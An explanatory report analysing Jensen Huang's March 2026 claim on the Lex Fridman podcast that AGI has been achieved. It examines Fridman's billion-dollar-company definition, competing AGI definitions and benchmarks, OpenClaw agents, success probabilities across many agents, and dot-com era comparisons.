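# Jensen Huang's caveats on AGI in the Lex Fridman interview, March 2026

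## What Huang said about AGI, in order

On 23 March 2026, Lex Fridman, a computer scientist and podcast host, published an interview with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. Nearly two hours in, Huang said, "I think we've achieved AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people across most or all kinds of thinking. Huang was responding to Fridman's definition, under which an AI counts as AGI if it can start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Within two minutes, Huang added that such a company could fail soon after its success, and that 100,000 AI agents had no chance of building Nvidia.

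### Huang, Nvidia and the terms

Huang co-founded Nvidia and has run it for more than three decades. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, writes that Huang once steered the company through near bankruptcy and that it was worth more than $4 trillion in March 2026. Its revenue was $215.9 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to the news site Parameter.

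Nvidia started out making graphics chips (GPUs) for video games. GPUs carry out many calculations at once, and AI researchers found that this suited training and running AI models. Nvidia now also designs the rest of the data-centre system, including the processors, networking, cooling and software. By Huang's count, a single rack of its newest system has 1.3 to 1.5 million components from about 200 suppliers. Most of the companies that build AI depend on such machines, so Huang has an obvious commercial interest in how far people think AI has come and how much further it can go. In the same interview, he said that intelligence would scale "by one thing, and that's compute", which is what Nvidia sells.

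AGI has no agreed definition or test. Kahn reports that some computer scientists avoid the word for this reason, while several leading AI companies say they are racing to build it. A listener therefore learns little from a claim that AGI has arrived without knowing which definition the speaker has in mind.

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files and code, rather than stopping once it has answered a question, as a chatbot does. GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces NemoClaw for the OpenClaw community* quotes a similar definition from Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, who said an agent understands a goal, plans the steps and then takes action to complete them. About half an hour into the interview, Huang told Fridman that an agent does research, searches databases, uses tools and, importantly, starts up further agents to help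 it, so that one agent soon becomes a large team. He compared this to hiring, saying that it is easier to scale Nvidia by taking on employees than to scale himself, and that with agents you can add workers as fast as you like. He returned to the subject of large numbers of agents an hour and a half later, with a different emphasis.

### OpenClaw in March 2026

The agent software Huang had in mind was OpenClaw, which is free and open source. Users send it instructions through a messaging app, and it carries them out using the files and programs they have given it access to. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version as Warelay in November 2025, about four months before the interview came out. It had several other names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, before becoming OpenClaw on 30 January 2026.

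OpenClaw supplies the software around a language model, and users choose the model. Kahn notes that the model can come from any of the top developers, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. An OpenClaw agent's abilities therefore depend heavily on its model. Huang made the same point to Fridman, saying that models such as Claude and GPT had to reach a certain level before this kind of software could work.

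Huang was already one of OpenClaw's most vocal admirers. At GTC, Nvidia's conference, shortly before the interview appeared, he called it "the operating system for personal AI" and compared it to Mac and Windows. Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'* reports that he also told the television host Jim Cramer that it was "definitely the next ChatGPT." With Fridman, he described what he expected any useful digital worker to do. It would use existing tools, open files and look things up, much as a household robot would read a microwave's manual instead of growing its own microwave. He said this list covered almost all of OpenClaw's properties, and concluded, "I think we've just reinvented the computer." Fridman wondered why OpenClaw had caught the public's attention more than Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Huang answered that consumers could reach it.

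Some of this was promotion. Nvidia had just released NemoClaw, which installs Nvidia's models and security software alongside OpenClaw, and Huang used the interview to explain how the security software worked. An agent can read sensitive information, run code and communicate with the outside world, but Nvidia's software lets it do only two of these at once. Fridman had raised the security worries, which were common at the time. Nvidia acknowledged them on its blog, along with concerns about privacy and the cost of running such agents.

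### The transcript and the date

The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, on Fridman's website, contains the full text of the conversation and links each turn to the matching moment in the video. According to a notice at the top, the transcript is "human generated, and may have errors."

Some of those errors fall in the AGI passage. The transcript twice has "Open-Claude" where the two men evidently mean OpenClaw. It also has Huang imagining that "a Claude" might build a web service, and describing people in China who send out "their Claudes" to earn money. Claude is the name of Anthropic's language models, and in quick speech it is hard to tell from "claw", which Huang had been using as a common noun for this kind of agent. Earlier in the interview, where the transcript spells OpenClaw correctly, he hoped to help it "become a better claw", and Nvidia's blog described its security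 software as meant for "executing claws more safely." "Claw" also fits Fridman's question, which was about software that acts on its own. An earlier stored copy of Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* has the same spellings in this passage.

The slip can mislead anyone who quotes the page. Huang's remark was about a type of agent that can run on several companies' models, but the page makes it look like a remark about one company's product. Noqta (2026), for example, reported Huang as saying that "a model like Claude" could create the web service.

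Times in this report and in the transcript follow the video. The chapter list on the episode page (Lex Fridman Podcast, *#494*) follows the audio version, which has about six minutes of sponsor messages and commentary near the start. Huang's claim comes at 1:56:31 in the video and at roughly 2:02:30 in the audio.

Monday 23 March is the better supported release date for the episode. The podcast directory Podrocket lists Lex Fridman Podcast's *#494* (2026) under that date, and Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell* also reports a Monday release. Parameter gives the date as 22 March. A difference in time zones may explain the discrepancy, though no outlet addresses it.

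### The exchange

Fridman and Huang had been talking about video games. In the turn that starts at 1:55:06, Fridman finished a remark about graphics and moved straight on to AGI. He credited Huang with observing that any AGI timeline depends on how AGI is defined. He then introduced his own definition, "this ridiculous definition perhaps," as an AI system that is "able to essentially do your job." He immediately restated this as the ability to start, grow and run a successful technology company.

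At 1:55:52, before Fridman could say how much the company had to be worth, Huang interrupted to ask, "A good one or a one?" The wording is odd and may be another transcript error. Huang seems to have wanted to know whether the company had to be any good or merely had to exist. Fridman replied that it had to be worth more than a billion dollars. He did not specify whether it had to be good in any other sense or how long it had to hold that value.

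Fridman then said the AI, for which he gave OpenClaw as the model, would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them, manage, and build a team of "some agents, some humans." He asked whether this was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away.

Even so, Huang said "I think it's now" at 1:56:31, less than forty seconds after hearing the billion-dollar figure. His next sentence was the one about having achieved AGI.

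At 1:56:35, Fridman checked that he had understood by asking whether Huang thought an AI system like this could run a company. Huang's reply began with "Possible", a more cautious word than "achieved", and his explanation was also cautious. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he pointed out. He said it was "not out of the question" that a claw could create "some interesting little app" that a few billion people suddenly used for 50 cents, and that went out of business shortly afterwards. He compared it to companies of the early internet era, most of whose websites he thought were no more sophisticated than what OpenClaw could generate in 2026.

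Fridman summed this up as going viral and making money from it. Huang agreed, but said he did not know what the product would be and could not have predicted the internet companies at the time either. Fridman remarked that the statement would excite a lot of people, who might conclude that they could launch an agent and get rich. In the turn that begins at 1:57:38, Huang replied that it was "happening right now", and that people in China were already getting their claws to look for jobs, do work and earn money. He said he would not be surprised by an instant hit, such as a cute digital influencer or an app that feeds something like a Tamagotchi, the virtual pet of the 1990s. A lot of people would use it for a couple of months, and then it would die away.

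At the end of that same turn he added: "Now, the odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA is zero percent."

Huang volunteered this limit. Fridman had last spoken about launching an agent and making a lot of money, and neither man had mentioned Nvidia since the subject of AGI came up. Huang stated the limit without a pause, just under two minutes after the claim, then moved straight on, at 1:58:28, to people's fears about losing their jobs. Kahn quotes both the claim and the limit, and places the limit "later in the same podcast", which is correct but could suggest a longer gap and a change of subject. Benzinga's report includes the claim and the short-lived company but omits the Nvidia remark.

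The transcript's layout makes the zero percent remark easy to miss. The "AGI timeline" chapter ends at 1:57:30, in the middle of the conversation about apps, and what follows is under "Future of programming". A reader who stops at the end of the AGI chapter will find Huang's claim and the app that soon fails, but not this remark.

How much Huang claimed depends on how one reads four parts of the exchange. He accepted Fridman's definition of AGI, allowed that the company could fail soon after succeeding, and excluded Nvidia. Fridman had also first named Huang's own job, then replaced it with the billion-dollar company. Whether agents can do the work Fridman listed is a separate question, and the evidence has to come from businesses that people have actually handed over to them.

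## The definition of AGI that Fridman proposed

Fridman appears to have revised his definition as he spoke. After suggesting an AI that could do Huang's job, he said "run", stopped, and changed it to "start, grow, and run". This made the test harder, because an AI that starts a company has to acquire the products, staff and customers it would inherit by taking over an existing one. Kahn writes that few AI researchers agree with the definition, which he considers more specific and narrower than most.

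### What the test requires

Fridman listed five kinds of work without explaining them, so he presumably meant them in their ordinary business senses. To innovate, the AI must create a product that people want and cannot already get. Finding customers means identifying those people and reaching them before competitors do. Selling involves pricing, persuasion and, with business customers, negotiation. Managing means deciding how to spend money, noticing when a plan is failing and changing it. Building a team of "some agents, some humans" involves choosing its members, dividing up the work and checking it.

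The billion-dollar minimum differs from the other requirements because it concerns the result rather than the work. A company could reach it without doing much of the work on Fridman's list, as in Huang's example. His imaginary app catches on by itself, so the AI hardly has to look for customers. Users pay 50 cents each, so there is nothing to negotiate, and an app simple enough for OpenClaw to write may not need a team. The AI would still have to come up with the idea, program the app and have a great deal of luck.

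Fridman also did not say how much the humans could do. In one team of agents and humans, an AI might found the company and hire people to carry out its plans, which is an executive's work. In another, a person might have the idea, put up the money, sign the contracts and step in whenever the agent gets stuck, and the company would look like any other start-up that relies heavily on AI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, on whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could build such a company. Luria thought it possible in theory, but "a hypothetical" until either one person with an AI model or an agent alone had built a billion-dollar business. It would be remarkable if one person did so with a model, but it would not show that the model could found or run a company.

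Small interventions count too. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did, and a test of the finished result alone would count that as a success, but Halperin had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours."

Whether an AI meets the definition also depends on how the company is valued. A public company's value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. A young private company usually gets its valuation from investors. If they pay $10 million for 1% of it, its implied value is $1 billion, even if it has never made a profit and nobody would buy the whole company at that price. Investors might pay more for a company simply because an AI ran it, in which case the valuation would partly reflect enthusiasm for AI.

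Finally, Fridman did not say how often the AI had to succeed. If attempts were independent, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of building a billion-dollar company would have about a 63% chance of building at least one in a million attempts. Real attempts would not be independent, because they would compete for the same customers, but with enough agents running, one success would still reveal little about how good any of them was. Fridman asked for a system "able" to do the work, which normally implies some reliability, whereas Huang replied that a hit was "not out of the question", which implies only that success is possible.

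### Definitions based on work and money

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a well-known definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This is much more demanding than Fridman's definition. A "highly autonomous" system could rely little on human helpers, and "most" work covers far more than running a technology company. But the charter does not specify which humans the systems must outperform or how to count the work, so its definition can't be used to score a model. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since issued new principles that focus more on the present and less on a future AGI. OpenAI's *Our principles* still uses the term, in a mention of working with "other AGI efforts".

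Kahn, citing The Information, writes that the agreement for Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The definition mattered legally because, under the companies' original 2019 deal, Microsoft was OpenAI's preferred commercial partner only for models short of AGI. OpenAI was far from earning such profits. It reportedly took in $13 billion in revenue in 2025, used up $8 billion in cash, and did not expect to break even until 2030.

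That clause no longer exists. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) has traced its history through the companies' statements. One revision required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On 27 February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition was unchanged, so it was still in force when Huang's interview came out. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the new terms they announced on 27 April, five weeks after the interview, removed the AGI clause. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030.

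Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had earlier suggested giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to obtain $1 million, a test much closer to Fridman's. Suleyman's version fixes the starting money, and anyone with access to the accounts can check the result. Fridman named no starting sum, and his target is a valuation a thousand times larger than Suleyman's $1 million.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that narrow technologies can be worth a great deal of money, which is an objection to all tests of this type. Its example is the iPhone, which can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. The objection applies only partly to Fridman's test, because he wanted an AI that would found and manage a company, which the iPhone did not do. It applies much better to Huang's example, in which a single product earns the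 money and the AI may have done little beyond creating it.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. The term covers physical tasks, which their definition of AGI leaves out. OpenAI's charter definition falls somewhere between the two.

### Definitions based on human abilities

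Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." They score this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists have derived from more than a century of test results. The score has ten parts, each counting for 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. A total of 100% means AGI.

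By this measure, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. The project page from Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for the same two models. OpenAI has released other models since GPT-5, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5 was already seven months old when Huang spoke, so its score cannot show whether the models then available to OpenClaw users were close to AGI.

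The total can also hide a serious gap. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the plain average because it lets excellent results in one area make up for a complete absence in another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this danger, writing that a model with a total of 90% and zero for memory storage would have "a form of 'amnesia'". They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

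A week before the interview, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a similar approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements or computer actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, evaluators would give the same range of unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate what share of the adults the system beats.

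Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems and score no real one. Good tests did not yet exist for several faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest to create some, and Kahn puts the prize money at $200,000. Kahn also writes that, under the framework, AGI would require at least median human performance on all ten faculties. The researchers are more cautious, writing that a system with that profile "is likely to perform well in many real-world contexts." They would still want further scrutiny of a system at the 99th percentile on all ten before drawing conclusions.

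They do not think such tests can replace trying a system on the actual job, which is roughly what Fridman's test does. They also favour testing the whole system, with its tools, over testing the model by itself. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that better software makes the model seem more intelligent, much as a calculator could make a person seem cleverer. Willison notes that Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's software around it, and 62.7% with the benchmark's default software. In Fridman's test the system would also include human colleagues, which makes it even harder to tell what the AI contributed.

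The AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose specific achievements instead. In a bet dated 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer searching questions about a new novel
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries to the standard of The New York Times
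- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code to a plain-language specification
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. They agree that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

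They also specified several things that Fridman left open. A panel of judges decides the outcome. The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve "little or no human" help. A reasonable cost for one task is about $1 million of computing plus ten weeks of one person's work. Different systems may do different tasks, within limits, but ten entirely separate systems would not count.

Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, and writes that such an adult can produce an Oscar-calibre screenplay, though hardly any can. Marcus and Brundage themselves count only four of the tasks as suited to ordinary adults. Two require expert ability, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. A reader commenting under their post similarly complained that the prize-winning books, films and discoveries were closer to superintelligence than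 to AGI.

When Astra came out in September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. A Physics Forums thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes the remark. This was one party's estimate, not a ruling by the judges, and three months later it is no longer a reliable guide to the current score, especially for the tasks on proofs and scientific discoveries.

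| Definition or test | What the AI must do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fridman's test | Start, grow and run a technology company worth over $1 billion | Huang: achieved; Luria: "a hypothetical" |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No score |
| OpenAI–Microsoft clause | Be capable of generating $100 billion in profits | Far from reached; companies dropped it in April 2026 |
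| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% across ten abilities | GPT-4: 27%; GPT-5: 57% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Match adults on ten faculties (the median, in Kahn's reading) | No real system scored |
| Marcus and Brundage | Do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | None so far, by Marcus's count in September 2026 |

### Where the test is harder and where it is easier

Fridman's test is extremely hard by human standards. Very few people have built a billion-dollar technology company, and those who did generally had staff, investors and some luck. The median adult in the DeepMind sample would fail, as would almost every well-educated adult. An AI could therefore match people across the full range of human thinking and still fail, so if no agent ever built such a company, that would not by itself show that AGI had not arrived.

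Fridman's test is easier in that it requires only one kind of success, so an AI can lack any ability its business does not need. A company selling a simple web service has little use for a sense of rhythm or the ability to follow a film, both of which appear in the tests from Hendrycks and colleagues. An AI can also make up for weaknesses with strengths that people lack, such as writing software very quickly and making thousands of attempts.

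How many abilities an AI needs to pass Fridman's test depends on how strictly one reads the words "grow, and run". Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers work around a model's inability to form lasting memories by feeding it very long documents, which it holds in working memory. They consider this expensive and think it fails on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. Managing a growing company is such a task, because a manager has to remember what customers complained about, what the company promised them and which plans have already failed. The full version of Fridman's test would therefore examine at least one ability on which GPT-5 scored zero, while Huang's example of launching an app is much less demanding and largely does not.

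Passing Fridman's test would still be a major economic event, but it would not show that an AI could do what most people can. Halperin, applying the stricter standard of the well-educated adult, told Roytburg in September that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding."

### Whether Huang only answered the question

Roytburg incorrectly wrote in the same article that Huang "defined the word himself" in March as the ability to create a $1 billion company. The definition was Fridman's, as the transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast shows and as Kahn had reported for Fortune in March.

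The error matters because it removes Huang's best defence, which is that he answered the question using the definition of AGI Fridman had just given. Huang went on to read that definition closely, noting what it required and what it left out. He did not adopt it as his own account of intelligence. About 17 minutes later, he described intelligence as perception, understanding, reasoning and planning, which is much closer to DeepMind's list than to a company valuation.

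Huang's wording weakens this defence. Fridman had asked for a number of years, and "I think it's now" was a complete answer. Huang then said "I think we've achieved AGI", using the general term without a qualification such as "by that definition". Most people who know the term take it to mean something broader. Kahn quotes Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who helped popularise it, describing an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do." Someone who sees Huang's sentence in a headline will reasonably think he meant something similar.

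Kahn believes that Huang knew what headlines would follow. That is a guess, but Huang does think about the effect of his public statements. Earlier in the interview, he said he uses his speeches at Nvidia's conferences to shape "the belief system of my partners in the industry." But those speeches are prepared, and he gave the AGI answer within seconds of hearing the end of the question. The evidence suggests that he was careless with a loaded word more than that he planned to deceive.

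*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes questions to ask about claims that AGI has arrived, including who wrote the definition, who gains from it and who verifies the result. Its reasoning is that whoever sets the definition also determines when people can say that AGI has arrived, which can affect company valuations and regulation. A company's definition is less suitable as a public standard if the company profits from a particular verdict, though the definition may still be correct. Fridman wrote the definition in this case, so the conflict of interest lay in the verdict. Huang, whose company gains from excitement about AI, decided that AI had met the definition, and no independent party checked.

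A claim without a definition is even harder to assess. At Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to judge whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Unlike Brockman's claim, Huang's in March was specific enough to test, since an AI that had founded and run a billion-dollar company would confirm it, but Huang did not name such an AI.

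## The company that need not last

When Fridman asked whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company, Huang argued from the wording of Fridman's definition and did not name an AI that had done so. The definition set a value but no duration, so Huang only had to show that an AI could build a company that was briefly worth $1 billion, even for a week.

Huang's remark about "forever" was his main argument as well as what journalists took to be a partial retreat. He told Fridman, "Possible, and the reason for that is this", and the reason was that Fridman had not said how long the company had to keep its value. Huang's imaginary app goes out of business, so it can meet the definition only if the company doesn't have to last. Kahn wrote that Huang "then hedged", and Keegan used the same words in *Jensen Huang*, a report for Sherwood News.

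Fridman said "successful" when he set out the definition, and few people would call a company successful if it closed within months. But when Huang asked whether it had to be a good company, Fridman answered with a dollar figure, which Huang could reasonably take as the whole requirement. Fridman's first response to the short-lived app was "Interesting", and he did not object that it broke his rules.

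### A few billion users at 50 cents

The app in Huang's example is a web service that "a few billion people" use for 50 cents before it closes. If two billion people each pay once, it reaches the $1 billion target. That is about a quarter of the world's population, and Huang imagined the app reaching its users "all of a sudden". An app with 100 million paying customers would ordinarily be a huge hit, but at 50 cents each it would take in only $50 million.

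Huang gave no prices or user numbers for his later examples, the cute digital influencer and the app that feeds something like a Tamagotchi. He was also vaguer about who would make them. In his first example, an agent creates the web service, but he spoke of "somebody" creating the influencer, which could easily mean a person using an AI tool. Even if it made a lot of money, an influencer that a person designed and promoted would not meet Fridman's definition.

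The $1 billion from the web service is one-time revenue. Fridman asked for a company *worth* more than $1 billion, and a company's worth depends on what a buyer would pay for its assets and likely future profits. If everyone knew that the app would close next month, its future sales would add almost nothing to the price.

The company could still reach the target in two ways. It could keep the money, since a company with $1 billion in the bank and no debts is worth about $1 billion until it pays the cash out. If payment fees, computing and tax took half of every 50 cents, the app would need four billion customers, rather than two billion, to end up with $1 billion. Alternatively, investors could expect the app to last. If it gained two billion paying users in a month, they might think it was the start of an extraordinary business and value it at many times its revenue until the users left.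 They would be wrong about its future, but the valuation would still count under Fridman's definition.

So Huang's example can pass the test, though revenue alone does not show that a company does. People easily confuse revenue with what a company is worth. Ten days after the interview came out, The New York Times described Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs, as a "$1.8 billion company" with two employees. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a reprint of the profile, describes how the founder, Matthew Gallagher, started it with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, which he used to write the software and website text, make advertisements and handle customer service.

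The $1.8 billion was Medvi's projected sales for 2026, up from $401 million in 2025. Techdirt's very hostile article, *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam*, points out that the newspaper acknowledged Medvi had no outside investors and "no official valuation". Without a valuation, nobody could tell whether Medvi was worth more than $1 billion or far less. A buyer would also have had to consider a warning letter from the US drug regulator and a lawsuit over spam, both described in the same article. Gallagher has said that the letter concerned an affiliate.

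Medvi would not have met Fridman's definition even with a valuation, because Gallagher was in charge. He had hired his brother and some contractors, and a partner company, OpenLoop Health, supplied the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. Sam Altman told The New York Times that he appeared to have won a bet about when AI would make a one-person billion-dollar company possible. The bet concerned how few people a company needs, which is a different question from Fridman's.

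Huang's example of a web service leaves out much of a founder's work. Of the three verbs in "start, grow, and run", it covers "start" best, since an agent writes the app and puts it online. The company grows, but Huang gave the agent no part in its growth. He said almost nothing about running the company, moving straight from its sudden success to its closure.

Yet serving a few billion people for even two months would be hard. The operator would have to keep the service running under a load that very few companies have handled, collect tiny payments in many countries, deal with fraud and refunds, and answer regulators. An agent that did all this would have shown much more than the ability to write a popular app. Huang did not discuss whether OpenClaw could do it.

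### From "achieved" to "possible"

Huang never withdrew the word "achieved", but the reasons he gave supported only a weaker claim, that such a company was "possible".

Under Fridman's definition, "achieved" would most naturally mean that an AI had already built such a company, or at least that a current AI would probably succeed if allowed to try. A mere possibility of success would not ordinarily count, just as having a lottery ticket does not count as becoming a millionaire.

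His remark about people in China whose agents were already earning money does not show that an agent could build a billion-dollar company, which is much harder than earning some money. He also gave no amounts.

A better defence of "achieved" is that an ability can exist before anyone uses it. A new car may be able to reach 200 kilometres an hour before anyone has driven it that fast. Fridman had asked for a system "able" to do the work, so Huang did not strictly need a finished company as proof. But a car maker can support its claim with engine measurements and tests of earlier models. The equivalent evidence here would be agents that had found customers, managed staff or built smaller companies by themselves. Huang cited no such evidence, only that OpenClaw could generate websites as sophisticated as most of those from the early internet era.

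Some of the coverage dropped Huang's caution. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East changed his "possible" to "can" in the headline *Jensen Huang Says AGI Is Here and It Can Run Companies Too*. The article itself was more careful, quoting Huang as saying that "an OpenClaw could create a web service" and noting that he played down expectations afterwards.

### One success from many attempts

Huang's weaker claim may well be true, because a very unlikely success becomes likely if enough agents try. Let *p* be the chance that one agent builds a billion-dollar company. Its chance of failing is 1 − *p*. If *n* agents try independently, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

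1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody knows what *p* is for an OpenClaw agent. The values below are invented for illustration, and the table shows the chance of at least one success.

| Chance for each agent | 100,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | almost 100% |

If each agent had a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million agents would produce one success on average. Anyone who asked one of these agents to build a billion-dollar company would almost certainly get nothing. News coverage would tend to hide this, because people would hear about the agent that succeeded and very little about the rest.

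Such agents could still be worth running. An attempt with a one-in-a-million chance of taking in $1 billion brings in $1,000 on average. If each attempt cost $100 in computing and other expenses, the owner of a million agents would spend $100 million and could expect to take in $1 billion, though with a 37% chance of getting nothing. Agents that were terrible at business could therefore make someone rich if they were cheap enough. This makes Huang's prediction of an instant hit plausible, but the prediction depends as much on the number and price of the agents as on their intelligence.

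The formula probably overstates the chance of success, because it assumes the attempts are independent. Agents that use the same language model and receive similar instructions are likely to have similar ideas. In the extreme case, a million agents would all build the same app and succeed or fail together, and the chance of a success would still be one in a million. Competition for the same customers would lower each agent's chances further.

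The sensitivity to *p* is a bigger problem for Huang's argument. With a million agents, the results in the table range from near-certain failure to near-certain success depending on *p*, which nobody has measured. Huang's only evidence about its value was the history of internet companies.

### The internet companies of the 1990s

Huang said there had been "a whole bunch" of companies like the one he imagined, though he named none, and that OpenClaw could match most of their websites in 2026. Several companies of that period did pass $1 billion in value and collapse soon afterwards, so he was right about how quickly this could happen. His argument also depends on the website having been most of what their founders built.

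It was a small part of Webvan, which sold groceries online. Webvan opened in the San Francisco area in June 1999, was briefly worth $7.6 billion on its first day of trading that November, and closed in July 2001. In those two years, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Webvan Could Have Learned from Tesco*, its managers built a 330,000-square-foot warehouse in Oakland with five miles of conveyor belts and hired the engineering firm Bechtel to build 26 more like it for $1 billion. They also ran a fleet of vans that delivered within a 30-minute window the customer chose, recruited the head of Andersen Consulting as chief executive, and took over a rival, HomeGrocer.

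By the end, Webvan had 2,000 employees and 750,000 active customers, and dealt with 75 distributors and 500 vendors, according to CBS News' *Grocery Dot-Com Folds*. It lost $453 million on sales of $178 million in 2000. The business depended on managing staff, serving customers and dealing with suppliers, and an agent that could write Webvan's website would have done very little of that work.

Webvan's liquidation gives a rough idea of what its software was worth without the rest of the company. Louis Borders, Webvan's founder, asked the bankruptcy court to let him buy the technology platform for $2.5 million and take on $500,000 in debt. That total is about 0.04% of Webvan's value on its first day of trading. Bankruptcy prices are low, so the software's true share was probably larger, but still very small.

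Drkoop.com fits Huang's description better. It was a health information website with support groups, and it owned no warehouses or vans. CNNMoney (2000) reported that investors drove its value up to $1.3 billion barely a month after it went public in 1999, when its total revenue to date was less than $1.5 million. Over the next ten months it lost more than 90% of that value. Cox (2002) reported in *Vitamin Seller Buys DrKoop Domain* that a vitamin seller bought the brand, domain names, website and users' email addresses for $186,000 in 2002.

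Even so, an agent could not have created Drkoop.com just by writing the site. The company was named after C. Everett Koop, a former US surgeon general whom many Americans knew and trusted. Internet News' *The First Celebrity Internet IPO* describes a five-year agreement that gave him an 11% stake, and plans to spend much of the IPO money on advertising featuring him. The company also agreed to supply health content to websites belonging to Infoseek and Disney, according to Internet News' *The Doctor Is Looking Healthy*. A month after going public, it signed a four-year, $89 million partnership with AOL (CNNMoney, 2015). Based on the percentages in Internet News' *Dr. Rasputin, I Presume?*, it had about 120 employees before it laid off 87 of them. At its peak, it spent up to $8 million a month.

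The closest match may be theGlobe.com, a site where users could create and post their own web pages. Todd Krizelman and Stephan Paternot founded it as 20-year-old students at Cornell University. When its shares began trading in 1998, the stock market valued it at $842 million, according to CNNMoney (2015). That is less than Fridman's $1 billion, but the shares had traded as high as $97 that day before closing at $63.50. If the $842 million reflects the closing price, the company was worth nearly $1.3 billion at the day's high. It would then have met Fridman's requirement for part of one day, which is long enough under his wording.

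None of these companies became valuable the way Huang's web service would. Webvan lost money, Drkoop.com had hardly any revenue, and neither had close to a billion customers. They were worth billions because investors expected huge profits that never came. The comparison therefore supports the idea that an AI's company could reach the required value through investors' enthusiasm, but gives little support to the idea that it could do so by collecting 50 cents from everyone. Investors would have to be willing to buy its shares, and in the 1990s it was people who persuaded them. David Beirne, an early backer of Webvan, told The New York Times that to raise the money "we had to promise investors rapid growth."

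### Luck and credit

Huang admitted that he "couldn't have predicted any of those companies" when they appeared. The best argument in his favour builds on this admission, because people do not normally hold luck against human founders. Krizelman and Paternot were lucky to sell shares at the height of a craze, and Borders was lucky that investors had so much money to give him. People still say that these men founded companies worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, even though they know the companies failed. If an agent had founded theGlobe.com, it would be unfair to dismiss its success as luck while giving two students full credit for the same thing.

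The argument also applies to how often agents succeed. Almost everyone who tried to build a billion-dollar company would fail, but people can still build them. Venture capitalists accept this and back many start-ups in the hope that a few will pay for the rest. By that standard, a high failure rate among agents would not prove that AI lacked the ability.

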